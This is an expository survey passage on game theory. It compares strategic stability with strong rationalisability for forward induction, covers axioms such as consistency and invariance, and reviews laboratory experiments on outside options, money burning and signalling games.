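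Kohlberg and Mertens started from equilibrium because they were asking which ways of playing are self-enforcing. Hillas and Kohlberg describe several settings in which that question makes sense. Game theorists might advise all the players and agree on their advice. Players who know only the rules might all form the same assessment because they have the same information. Or the players might reach a non-binding agreement before the game. In each case the players share an expectation about how the game will be played, and that expectation is self-defeating if it gives any player a reason to deviate.

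Van Damme shows that the same test leads to rationalisability if a theory may recommend several strategies to each player. Suppose everyone knows the recommended sets, and a player may hold any belief that gives positive probability only to recommended strategies. Each recommended strategy must then be a best reply to some such belief, since otherwise the other players would know that nobody will use it. The largest sets that pass this test are the rationalisable strategies. If the theory recommends one mixed strategy to each player, the test yields Nash equilibrium. Both approaches therefore require a theory of rational play to be self-enforcing, but they differ in how precisely they assume players can predict one another.

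### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked how much players must know about each other for equilibrium to follow. Rational players who know each other's strategies are in equilibrium, but this result does not usefully cover mixed strategies. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore treat a mixed strategy as a *conjecture*, a probability distribution representing one player's beliefs about another's choice, so players need not randomise.

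In their theorem for two players, the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. If the players are Rowena and Colin, any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose must be a best reply to her conjecture, because he knows that conjecture and knows that she is rational. The same holds for any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose, so each conjecture uses only best replies to the other.

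This requires much less than common knowledge. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin each get 2 if they coordinate on one pair of moves, 1 if they coordinate on another, and 0 otherwise. They play the second pair, and each knows the other's move. But Rowena thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that Colin is unsure what she will do and has chosen irrationally. The players are in equilibrium although neither their choices nor their rationality are common knowledge.

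With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also assume that the conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Without these assumptions, two players may disagree about what a third will do, and then no single mixed strategy represents the others' beliefs about that player.

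Another difficulty remains even if they agree. Hillas and Kohlberg describe two players who each get 9 if both take a risk and 8 if both play safe, while someone who takes the risk alone gets 0. A third player must guess what they will do. If she is unsure whether rational people generally take such risks, she may assign probability 1/2 to both taking it and 1/2 to both playing safe. This belief is sensible even if the two choose independently, but no pair of independent mixed strategies produces it, so it cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium.

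Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can end up in equilibrium by accident. They also do not select among equilibria. In the outside-option game, Player II may be certain that Player I will choose T, while Player I thinks II would probably reply with R. If each knows the other's conjecture, all the conditions hold, yet every KM-stable set excludes this equilibrium.

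### Interpreting a move that contradicts the equilibrium

Equilibrium-based forward induction explains a deviation by assuming that the deviating player expected the equilibrium, but the deviation may be evidence that the player did not expect it.

In the game with the weak and the strong incumbent, stability rejects the outcome in which both signal "weak", on the ground that only a strong incumbent could gain from deviating to "strong". But a weak incumbent who expects a fight after "weak" and none after "strong" gets −2 from signalling "weak" and −1 from signalling "strong". An entrant who unexpectedly sees "strong" may therefore conclude that a weak incumbent with these expectations sent it.

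Strong rationalisability allows this conclusion. Suppose that the two types of incumbent may have different beliefs, and that the entrant initially gives the weak type a probability of 0.1. The procedure then deletes only one plan, which is to fight after both signals. The weak type cannot be more likely than 0.1 after every signal the entrant expects, so after at least one of them it is better not to fight. Everything else survives:

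- Each type of incumbent tells the truth if it expects no fight, and lies if it expects a fight only after the true signal.
- The entrant fights only after "weak" if it expects the truth.
- The entrant fights only after "strong" if it expects everyone to signal "weak" and would take a "strong" signal for a bluff.
- The entrant never fights if it expects everyone to signal "strong" and would attribute a "weak" signal to the strong type.

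So both types may signal "weak", and the entrant may plan to fight only after "strong". Stability rules out this behaviour.

Defenders of stability can answer that their case does not depend on any account of what the deviating player expects, since Govindan and Wilson derived forward induction from invariance and sequential equilibrium in two-player games with generic payoffs. But this answer persuades only readers who already accept that the players expect an equilibrium, because sequential equilibrium assumes it.

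Several authors have looked for positions between equilibrium and rationalisability. Philip Reny's *explicable equilibrium*, from 1992, keeps the assumption that players expect an equilibrium, but also assumes that they explain a surprising move as rational behaviour where they can. In 1990, Joel Sobel, Lars Stole and Iñigo Zapater fixed an equilibrium outcome of a signalling game and applied rationalisability to the messages that nobody sends under that outcome. Guarino counts their paper among those that connect the two approaches.

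Emiliano Catonini (2021) studied non-binding agreements that players make before a game. When a player breaks the agreement, the others try to explain the move by considering that player's rationality and beliefs about whether the others will keep to the agreement. Under this reasoning, some self-enforcing agreements lead to outcomes that are not subgame perfect, and some subgame perfect outcomes cannot result from any self-enforcing agreement.

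Whether a deviating player expected the equilibrium is partly a question of fact. If the players explicitly agreed on an equilibrium, it is reasonable to assume that everyone had it in mind. That assumption is less reasonable if the equilibrium is only one of several that an analyst has calculated.

### Strong rationalisability and invariance

Govindan and Wilson's derivations rely on invariance, but invariance does not seem to count against rationalisability. Ordinary rationalisability, like Nash equilibrium, uses only the payoff table. Strong rationalisability uses the game tree, but it is less sensitive than sequential equilibrium to how the tree is drawn.

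Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, identified the changes to a game tree that leave strong rationalisability unaffected. They call two strategies of a player *behaviourally equivalent* if they allow play to reach the same information sets of that player and choose the same moves there. Strong rationalisability does not distinguish between such strategies, because it requires a strategy to be optimal only at information sets that the strategy itself does not rule out. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if, once such strategies are merged, the same combinations of strategies lead to the same end points. Battigalli and colleagues prove that two trees are equivalent in this sense exactly when one can be turned into the other by coalescing or splitting a player's successive moves and by interchanging moves that are in effect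 simultaneous.

In the outside-option game, sequential equilibrium rejects T only after one splits Player I's move or adds the lottery Z. Strong rationalisability rejects T in the original tree and in both modified trees, because it deletes B in the first round.

Strong rationalisability violates invariance in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, because adding a superfluous move can change its result. It deletes Fight in the entry game, but Fight survives if the store has to choose without knowing whether the entrant has come in. The two trees have the same payoff table.

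Someone who accepts their argument for invariance will see this as a defect, but someone who thinks it matters what a player has seen before choosing will not. Battigalli and colleagues point out that players may even distinguish between trees that differ only in the order of unobserved moves, since only the player who moves first can worry about being spied on.

Invariance does not require equilibrium, since Bicchieri and Schulte's procedure for deleting weakly dominated strategies gives the same result on a game's tree as on its table. Invariance may therefore be a reason to prefer one version of rationalisability to another, without being a reason to prefer equilibrium.

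### Consistency, an axiom that stability violates

Other axioms lead to Nash equilibrium without any refinement. The best known is *consistency*. If some players commit to their part of a solution, the others face a smaller game, called the *reduced game*, in which the committed players' strategies are fixed. A solution concept is consistent if the remaining players' strategies are always a solution of the reduced game. This seems natural, since the committed players do only what everyone expected.

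*The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form* (Bezalel Peleg and Tijs, 1992) used this idea to characterise Nash equilibrium. Its axiom of *one-player rationality* requires the solutions of a one-player game to be the choices with the highest payoff. Together with consistency, this ensures that every solution is a Nash equilibrium, because once all players but one have committed to their strategies, the last player faces a one-player game and must choose a best reply. A third axiom, *converse consistency*, requires a profile to be a solution if it gives a solution in every reduced game, and this ensures that every Nash equilibrium is a solution.

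Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, showed that the third axiom can be replaced by existence. Any concept that has a solution for every finite game and satisfies one-player rationality and consistency must include every Nash equilibrium, so no proper refinement can meet all three requirements.

A variant of the entry game shows why. Suppose the entrant, the store and a newspaper move simultaneously, and the newspaper's move is to predict whether the store plans to fight. The newspaper gets 1 for correctly predicting Fight, 3 for correctly predicting Acquiesce, and 0 for a wrong prediction. In addition to its usual payoffs, the store gains 2 if the prediction is wrong and loses 2 if it is right.

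Let *f* be the probability that the store fights. If *f* is above 3/4, the newspaper predicts Fight, and the store does better by acquiescing for certain. If *f* is below 3/4, the newspaper predicts Acquiesce, and the store does better by fighting for certain. So *f* must be 3/4. Entering then gives the entrant 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 from staying out, so the entrant stays out. The store is willing to mix only if the newspaper makes each prediction with probability 1/2. This is the only Nash equilibrium, so every refinement that always has a solution must select it.

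If the newspaper commits to predicting by a fair coin toss, the store's gains and losses from the prediction average out to zero whatever the store does, which leaves the ordinary entry game in table form. Consistency then requires that the entrant staying out and the store fighting with probability 3/4 be a solution of that game. Subgame perfection rejects this empty threat in the tree, and admissibility rejects it in the table. Stability also rejects it, so stability must violate consistency.

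One defence of stability is that the commitment removes something relevant. Before it, the slightest change in the newspaper's prediction would give the store a strict reason to fight or to acquiesce. Afterwards, only the chance that the entrant comes in can break the store's tie, and that chance favours acquiescing. Stability takes account of such small possibilities, while the reduced game keeps only the committed player's expected behaviour. Mertens's small worlds property avoids the problem because it lets us drop the newspaper only if its choice does not affect the other players' payoffs.

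Dufwenberg, Norde and Reijnierse, in *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions*, extended consistency to solutions that assign a set of strategies to each player. They found that such solutions can have desirable properties that solutions consisting of single profiles cannot, and proposed them as a new direction for normative game theory. Their solutions allow every combination of strategies from the players' sets, as rationalisability does, whereas a stable set contains only equilibria.

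### Tossing a coin between two games

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, obtained a similar result without changing the set of players. They assume that every game has a solution and that solutions satisfy three axioms:

- *Consequentialism*: a player can shift probability freely between duplicate actions, and deleting a duplicate changes nothing else.
- *Consistency*: a profile that is a solution of two games with the same actions is also a solution if a coin toss decides which of them the players are in and they choose before seeing the result.
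- *Rationality*: an action that is strictly better than all of a player's other actions, whatever the others do, has positive probability.

Only Nash equilibrium satisfies all of the axioms. The rationality axiom is very weak, since it does not even require a player to choose a strictly dominant action with certainty. The consistency axiom differs from Peleg and Tijs's axiom of the same name.

Brandl and Brandt first prove that the axioms exclude everything but equilibria. Suppose a concept accepts a profile in which some player would do better by switching to an action *a*. One can build a new action with the same payoffs as any mixture of old ones by duplicating actions, permuting the duplicates and averaging the resulting games. The axioms determine how probability moves to the new action. One can therefore construct a game in which each player almost always uses a single action that stands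 for their original strategy, while that player never uses *a*. Mixing a little of every other action into these main ones then makes *a* strictly better than all the player's alternatives, so the concept violates the rationality axiom. To show that a concept must accept every equilibrium, they write the game as an average of games in which that equilibrium is the only one.

Both rationalisability and refinements violate the coin-toss axiom. In this example the column player always gets 0, and the table lists the row player's payoffs:

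| | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Coin toss, Top** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Coin toss, Bottom** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without S, Bottom is rationalisable in Game 1 because the row player may expect L, and in Game 2 because the row player may expect R. But Top strictly dominates Bottom when a coin toss decides which game is played. The two justifications for Bottom rely on different beliefs, so they cannot support the same choice in the combined game.

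With S included, Bottom and S form a perfect equilibrium in each game but not in the combined game, where Top weakly dominates Bottom. The pair is also a KM-stable set by itself in each game, because the column player is indifferent and can make Bottom a best reply, whatever the trembles, by playing L with small probability in Game 1 or R with small probability in Game 2. Here too, Bottom is justified in each game by small possibilities that differ between the games.

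The axioms of Brandl and Brandt therefore support equilibrium against rationalisability, but they also rule out all refinements. Someone who wants to reject empty threats has to say why behaviour that is the same in both games need not carry over to the coin toss. The natural reason is that the players' beliefs about unexpected moves differ between the games, and the coin-toss axiom ignores those beliefs. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) extends the axiomatic approach to solution concepts that allow the players' choices to be correlated.

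### Small doubts about the game itself

Stability tests an equilibrium against small mistakes in a game whose payoffs everyone knows. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) tests predictions against small doubts about the game. It builds on an example of Ariel Rubinstein's in which two players each choose whether to attack. If both attack, each gets *θ*. If only one attacks, that player gets *θ* − 1. A player who does not attack gets 0. If everyone knows that *θ* is 0.4, "both attack" and "neither attacks" are both strict equilibria, so each is stable.

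Now suppose *θ* is 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability, and only Player 1 learns which. If it is 0.4, Player 1's computer sends Player 2 a message, Player 2's computer confirms it, Player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability 1/2, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

Player 1 does not attack if *θ* is −0.4. If Player 2 gets no message, the probability that *θ* is −0.4 is 2/3, so she does not attack either. If Player 1 sends a message and gets no reply, the probability that the message never arrived is 2/3. His expected payoff from attacking is then at most (2/3)(−0.6) + (1/3)(0.4), or about −0.27, so he does not attack. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so nobody ever attacks. Yet after many messages, both players know that *θ* is 0.4, know that the other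 knows it, and so on for many levels.

If the alternative value is 1.2 instead of −0.4, attacking is always best for a Player 1 who learns that *θ* is 1.2. The same chain of reasoning then leads everyone to attack. After enough messages, someone who could check only the first hundred levels of the players' beliefs could not tell the two situations apart.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. If an action is rationalisable for a player in a finite model of the players' beliefs, then there are beliefs arbitrarily close to that player's, level by level, for which it is the only rationalisable action, and it remains so after further small changes. Any refinement that always has a solution must select the action for those beliefs. A refinement's prediction is therefore robust to such doubts only if it holds for all rationalisable strategies, and a prediction that does so can be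 made without the refinement.

Even the prediction that the players will coordinate is not robust. Player 1's beliefs may resemble those in the version with 1.2 while Player 2's resemble those in the version with −0.4, so only Player 1 attacks. The theorem therefore affects Nash equilibrium as much as stability, and also affects strong rationalisability where this excludes strategies that ordinary rationalisability allows.

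The result depends on what counts as a small doubt. Before anyone learns anything, the probability that *θ* is 0.4 is only 1/2, so the model as a whole is far from one in which everyone knows the value. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required this initial probability to be close to 1. Under that condition, nearby models can still lead to no attack, but not to an attack by everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many situations have no such initial stage, and that the model-builder invents it to describe the players' current beliefs.

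They also assume that any action might turn out to be strictly dominant. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this often makes the test needlessly demanding, since it relaxes all common knowledge about payoffs. He studies what happens when players still share some of that knowledge. The assumption can fail in game trees. In the entry game, for example, no payoffs at the end points could make Fight strictly dominant, because the store's plan makes no difference if the entrant stays out.

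Dynamic games can still have this problem. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove a related theorem for games without a fixed end. For any achievable payoffs in a repeated game that give each player at least what that player can secure alone, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalisable ones. This holds even if the players remain certain of the repeated game's payoff structure and of how they discount the future.

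### Where the predictions agree

Despite these disagreements, stability incorporates much of the reasoning behind rationalisability. Applying Proposition 6A repeatedly shows that, for any order of deleting dominated strategies, every KM-stable set contains an equilibrium that survives the deletions. If some order leaves only one profile, every KM-stable set contains that profile.

The money-burning game is an example. Player I can burn 2 units or keep them before the players choose between (U, L) and (D, R). Player II's plans give her reply after burning and then her reply after keeping:

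| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burn, U** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| **Burn, D** | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −1, 4 | −1, 4 |
| **Keep, U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep, D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

"Keep, D" strictly dominates "Burn, D". Once that row is deleted, LL weakly dominates RL, and LR weakly dominates RR. "Burn, U" then gives Player I 2 for certain and strictly dominates "Keep, D". Then LL weakly dominates LR, and against LL "Keep, U" gives Player I 4, more than the 2 from "Burn, U". These are the same five rounds as under strong rationalisability, applied to the table. Every KM-stable set therefore contains the equilibrium in which Player I keeps the money and both players go on to his favourite outcome. A connected solution contains no other outcome, because every equilibrium connected to this one leads to the same play.

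Deleting dominated strategies is harder to justify as a description of how players reason, because the result can depend on the order. Hillas and Kohlberg use this game:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A weakly dominates C and D. If we delete both, Z strictly dominates X and Y, and then A strictly dominates B, which leaves (A, Z). If we first delete only D, an equal mixture of Y and Z strictly dominates X, and we can then delete X and B in turn. But A and C now give Player I the same payoffs, so C, Y and Z all remain. Deleting C together with D amounts to treating them as equally unlikely, although C is a best reply to Z and D is not.

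Every KM-stable set contains (A, Z), and {(A, Z)} is itself robust because Player II's occasional mistakes with X make A strictly better than C. So {(A, Z)} is the only KM-stable set, and it is compatible with both orders.

Hillas and Kohlberg think only a milder strengthening of rationalisability is well motivated. It consists of one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by any number of rounds of deleting strictly dominated ones. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg derived this procedure from slight uncertainty about payoffs, and Tilman Börgers derived it from almost common knowledge of rationality. In the money-burning game, it deletes "Burn, D" and stops. Reaching the stable outcome without assuming equilibrium therefore requires strong rationalisability's stronger assumptions about how players explain surprises.

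### Where the predictions differ

In other games, no amount of reasoning about rationality leads to an equilibrium. In van Damme's game, Player I can take a payoff of 2 or go in and play U or D, while Player II chooses L, C or R. For L, C and R respectively, the payoffs are (3, 3), (0, 2) and (3, 0) after U, and (0, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3) after D.

Every strategy in this game is strongly rationalisable. Player I plays U if he expects L, plays D if he expects C, and takes the 2 if he thinks L and C equally likely. Player II plays L if she expects U, plays R if she expects D, and plays C if she thinks U and D equally likely. Each strategy is a best reply to some belief, so the first round deletes nothing and the procedure stops.

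In a stable solution, either both players get 3 or Player I takes the 2. Strong rationalisability also allows Player I to go in and play D, expecting C, while Player II plays L, expecting U. Both then get 0. Neither player reasons badly, and each has a rational explanation for the other's play, but both explanations are wrong. To exclude this result, one has to assume that the players' expectations about each other are correct, and the axioms for stability start from that assumption.

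## What laboratory experiments find

People in a laboratory may not see every consequence of the rules and of each other's rationality, as the players in the previous sections do. If they play differently from what stability or strong rationalisability implies, the theory predicts their behaviour badly. It may still be right about ideal players, but it is less useful as advice, because acting on forward induction helps only if the other player draws the same inference.

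Experimenters control how much money subjects earn, but not what else subjects care about. Someone who turns down money to avoid an unfair division may be reasoning perfectly well about payoffs that the experimenter left out of the game. Each experiment therefore tests a theory of reasoning together with the assumption that players care only about their own earnings. Many experimenters have subjects play the same game repeatedly with changing partners, so the results reflect experience as well as reasoning.

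When people play through a game tree, experimenters cannot observe what they would have done at information sets that play did not reach. Some experimenters therefore use the *strategy method*, in which subjects submit complete plans and a computer works out the result. This assumes that the choices people plan in advance are the ones they would make during play, which is close to what invariance assumes about ideal players.

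### The same game as a tree and as a table

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave subjects two-person games both as trees and as tables. All the games had the same equilibrium outcome, but the presentation significantly affected subjects' choices. Subjects were much more likely to make empty threats, and to fear them, when the game appeared as a single simultaneous choice than when it had several stages. In the entry game, this would mean that more stores choose Fight, and more entrants stay out, when they see only the table.

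Stability rules out the threat in both the tree and the table. The effects were strongest in the simplest games, where it should be easiest to see that the two offer the same choices, so the effort of reading a table probably doesn't explain the difference in play.

Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, studied trees with the shape of the entry game, in which each player has two strategies and sees all earlier moves. They also found systematic differences between play in the trees and in the equivalent tables.

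The order of moves can also affect how people play. David Kreps asked in 1990 whether any two game trees with the same payoff table would lead reasonable subjects to play significantly differently. Rapoport's *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (1997) reports such differences in experiments on paying for public goods, sharing a limited resource and pure coordination. One possible explanation is that later players expect the first mover to aim for his or her own favourite outcome, and adapt to this even though they cannot see the move.

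In a *centipede game*, such as the four-move game that Govindan and Wilson analysed, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method* (Battigalli, 2024) discusses evidence that subjects play these games differently when they decide move by move than when they choose in advance where to stop. *Representation effects in the centipede game* shows that subjects' choices also moved further from the equilibrium, in which the first player stops at once, when the payoffs were harder to take in. Some choices that look like poor strategic reasoning may therefore come from misunderstanding the game.

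Learning offers another explanation. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (2022) points out that a tree and its table can give players different information after each round. In a tree, people who always stop early never find out what the others would have done next. If they play the table and see each other's complete plans at the end, they find out without experimenting. Even patient learners can therefore settle on different outcomes in the two presentations.

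### An outside option before a conflict

Many tests of forward induction use the *battle of the sexes*, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Van Damme's version works like Pahl and Pimienta's variant of the outside-option game. Player I can take 2 or enter the battle of the sexes, where the players get (3, 1), (1, 3) or nothing. By forward induction, if Player I enters, Player II should infer that Player I is aiming for the payoff of 3.

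Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) tested this inference in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*. Without an outside option, each player tried for their own favourite outcome about two thirds of the time. Two players who do this independently match in only 4/9 of cases. Adding the outside option changed play, but Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. They also note that the option makes one player stand out, which can make that player's favourite outcome a *focal point*, an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it is conspicuous.

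Experiments can separate these explanations by using an outside option so small that rejecting it reveals nothing. Forward induction then gives no reason to favour Player I, but a focal point still could. *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) reviews experiments in which subjects reached the same outcome whether or not forward induction predicted it. In others, forward induction predicted play well when subjects saw the game as a tree but poorly when they saw it as a table.

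Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward Induction*, asked subjects to report their thinking while playing a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of forward induction. These subjects were more likely to act as forward induction recommends than those who reasoned in other ways, such as from the advantage of moving first. A small fraction of subjects understood the argument but doubted that the other player would. This suggests that at least some people reason by forward induction and do not just choose focal points that happen to agree with it.

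### When an equal division is available

Balkenborg and Nagel ran their experiment in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, with 154 students in 13 sessions. Two players divide 12 points by choosing simultaneously between (9, 3) and (6, 6), and both get 0 if their choices differ. In half the rounds, chosen at random, Player I can first take an outside option that pays (7, 4).

Players who expect the equal division after entry will conclude that Player I should take the 7. Going in to get 6 makes no sense, however, so forward induction implies that a Player I who goes in is aiming for the 9, and Player II should agree. Stability and the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies both select (9, 3). The subjects played 50 rounds, with these results:

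| Result | With the option (1,883 plays) | Without the option (1,817 plays) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player I takes (7, 4)** | 88.1% | not available |
| **Equal division** | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| **Unequal division** | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| **Mismatch** | 5.8% | 13.2% |

Forward induction failed almost completely as a prediction. Player I went in 224 times and tried for the 9 in 57% of these cases, but Player II agreed to it in only 18%. Trying for the 9 earned about 1.6 points on average, far less than the 7 that Player I gave up by going in. The attempt would have been worthwhile only if Player II had agreed at least 78% of the time.

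However, both players chose the unequal division more often after entry than when Player I had no option. Player I's rate of choosing it rose from 11% to 57%, and Player II's from 4% to 18%. In sessions where Player I used the forward induction strategy more often, Player II also went along with it more often in the final rounds, though never often enough to make the strategy profitable.

Parts of the design also tested invariance. In most sessions Player II chose a division first, without Player I seeing the choice, and in the others Player I chose first. The order made no significant difference, unlike in the games that Rapoport studied. At the end of each session, subjects handed in complete plans for five rounds, and Player I again took the outside option 89% of the time.

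Fairness is one possible explanation. In experiments where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing, an estimated 40% to 70% of players would reject 3 out of 12. If more than two ninths of those in Player II's role would do the same, trying for the 9 gives Player I an expected payoff below 7. A Player II who knows this should conclude that a Player I who goes in prefers (6, 6) to (7, 4) and is aiming for the equal division.

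But this inference takes four rounds of deleting dominated strategies, one more than forward induction needs in the original game, and few fair-minded players acted on it. Based on other experiments, Balkenborg and Nagel would have expected about 20% of those in Player I's role to be fair-minded enough to go in, but entry followed by the equal division occurred in about 5% of plays. They think a better fit is a different equilibrium of the fairness model, in which even fair-minded players take the outside option.

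Fairness alone does not explain the contrast with the battle of the sexes either. If (3, 9) replaced (6, 6) in the Bonn game, a Player II who would rather get nothing than 3 against 9 would still refuse. Yet in the comparable experiments with a battle of the sexes, subjects who went in tended to reach Player I's favourite outcome. The alternative Player I passed up seems to matter. Responders reject (8, 2) more often when the proposer's only alternative is (5, 5) than when it is (2, 8).

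### Limited depth of reasoning

Another explanation is that players reason only a few steps ahead. In *level-k* models, a level-1 player chooses a best reply to a simple guess about the others, often that all their choices are equally likely. A level-2 player chooses a best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In the Bonn game, a level-1 Player I expects 4.5 from trying for the 9 and 3 from trying for the equal division, so he takes the 7. A level-1 Player II expects 1.5 from agreeing to the unequal division and 3 from insisting on the equal one, so she insists.

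Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, let players revise their beliefs during the game. A player who sees an unexpected move attributes it to the highest level of reasoning below their own that could explain it. If no lower level can explain it, the player returns to their original belief.

With the same guess, this rule leads to the outside option at every level in the Bonn game. A level-2 Player I expects Player II to insist on the equal division, so entering would give him 6, less than the 7 from the outside option. A level-2 Player II cannot explain Player I's entry by level-1 reasoning, so she returns to the guess that both of his choices are equally likely, and she insists. The same reasoning repeats at all higher levels. Forward induction therefore fails in this model because of the initial guess, and it would fail however many steps the players reasoned.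 Strong rationalisability gives the opposite result because it starts from every possible belief, including the one that makes entering worthwhile.

Under the same guess, Player I also stays out of van Damme's battle of the sexes, because going in is worth at most 1.5 to him and the outside option gives him 2. The guess therefore does not explain why those who went in tended to get their favourite outcome. Schipper and Zhou hope to learn which features of human reasoning matter by comparing how well several such models fit the same data. As a first step, they reanalysed the experiments of Cooper and colleagues, Balkenborg and Nagel, and Evdokimov and Rustichini.

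Experience can also keep players at the outside option. A Player I who always takes it never tests his beliefs about what would happen if he went in. If he occasionally goes in and Player II usually insists on the equal division, he sees that he was right to stay out. Learning models in which players keep experimenting usually lead to the forward induction outcome, because it is the only strict equilibrium of the reduced normal form, but they do so in the very long run, and people in a laboratory play for only a few hours.

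### Burning money

In theory, a player can gain from being able to burn money without burning any, because not burning it also reveals what the player intends to do. Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that subjects burned money only about 6% of the time. This agrees with the prediction that nobody will burn any, but the rest of the evidence suggests that forward induction was not the reason subjects rarely did so.

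The player who could burn money gained an advantage when subjects saw the game as a tree, but not when they saw it as a table. With the tree, a player whose first choice was between two identical games also gained an advantage, although that choice reveals nothing about later intentions. Huck and Müller argue that moving first makes a player's preferences focal even when the move has no effect on payoffs.

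To make the game easier to follow, experimenters in Wrocław later showed 96 students the payoffs as sets of figures on a screen and had them practise first without the burning option. In one version, Player I gets 6 from his favourite outcome, 4 from Player II's favourite and 3 if they both try for their own or both give way. Burning money lowers each payoff by 1. Since Player I can secure 3 without burning, burning makes sense only if he hopes to get 5 from his favourite outcome.

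Player I burned money in 37.5% of rounds. After he did so, both players were more likely to make the choices that led to his favourite outcome. This effect was much weaker in a control treatment where Player I had to press one of two keys without knowing which would burn the money, so moving first cannot explain all of it.

The evidence was weaker for the other half of the argument, that *not* burning money also signals ambition. Player I got his favourite outcome in about 12% of the rounds in which he deliberately kept the money, compared with 8% when he kept it by chance. Subjects seem to have understood the signal sent by burning money much better than the inference that depends on it. Stability and strong rationalisability both require the complete argument, which implies that Player I never burns money and always gets the 6.

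### Signalling games

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the Intuitive Criterion in 1992, using signalling games in which it rejects one of two equilibria. With repetition, subjects mostly moved towards the equilibrium that the criterion keeps. In later experiments, they changed the payoffs so that inexperienced players' early choices favoured the equilibrium that the criterion rejects, and play could then move towards it. The expectations receivers formed in the early rounds seemed to matter more than the argument about who could gain from a deviation.

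Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter published a broader test in 1994. They ranked refinements from mildest to strictest and chose games in which neighbouring refinements select different equilibria. Subjects tended to choose the more refined equilibrium up to the conditions Banks and Sobel had proposed, but this tendency did not hold for stricter refinements. This fits the worry that each step beyond the Intuitive Criterion relies on finer comparisons, which real senders and receivers may not make.

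### Which results separate the two kinds of forward induction

Equilibrium-based and rationalisability-based forward induction predict the same play in the Bonn game, in the battle of the sexes with an outside option worth 2, and in the money-burning games, so results from these games support or undermine both equally. Distinguishing them requires more specialised games. Guarino describes even separating forward from backward induction in experiments as a challenging problem.

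The results on empty threats distinguish strong rationalisability from stability. Strong rationalisability excludes Fight only when the store sees the entrant come in, whereas stability excludes it either way. Schotter and colleagues found that behaviour differed in this direction between the two presentations, which anyone who accepts invariance must attribute to error. But sequential equilibrium also excludes Fight only when the store sees the entrant come in, so the finding counts against invariance more than against equilibrium.

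Signalling games can help test the two approaches against each other because strong rationalisability allows far more behaviour than the Intuitive Criterion, as in the game with the weak and the strong incumbent. Strong rationalisability allows subjects to settle on the equilibrium that the criterion keeps, but doesn't predict that they will. When they do, the result supports the equilibrium-based approach, but only for players who have had many rounds to form shared expectations.

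The most direct test uses a game like Reny's, in which strong rationalisability and stability agree on the outcome but differ over what Player II does after an unexpected pass. Strong rationalisability requires her to pass too. Stability allows her to pass or stop, because every Mertens-stable set contains both the backward induction equilibrium and the equilibrium that remains after deleting dominated strategies. If she usually stopped, this would count against strong rationalisability but not stability.

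*What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 students with little or no knowledge of game theory played turn-taking games against a computer. The students slightly favoured the reply that forward induction recommends. But most explained their choices by their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer, so their replies alone do not show that they were reasoning by forward induction. Guarino's version of strong rationalisability might help, since an experimenter can apply it without knowing the players' attitudes to risk.
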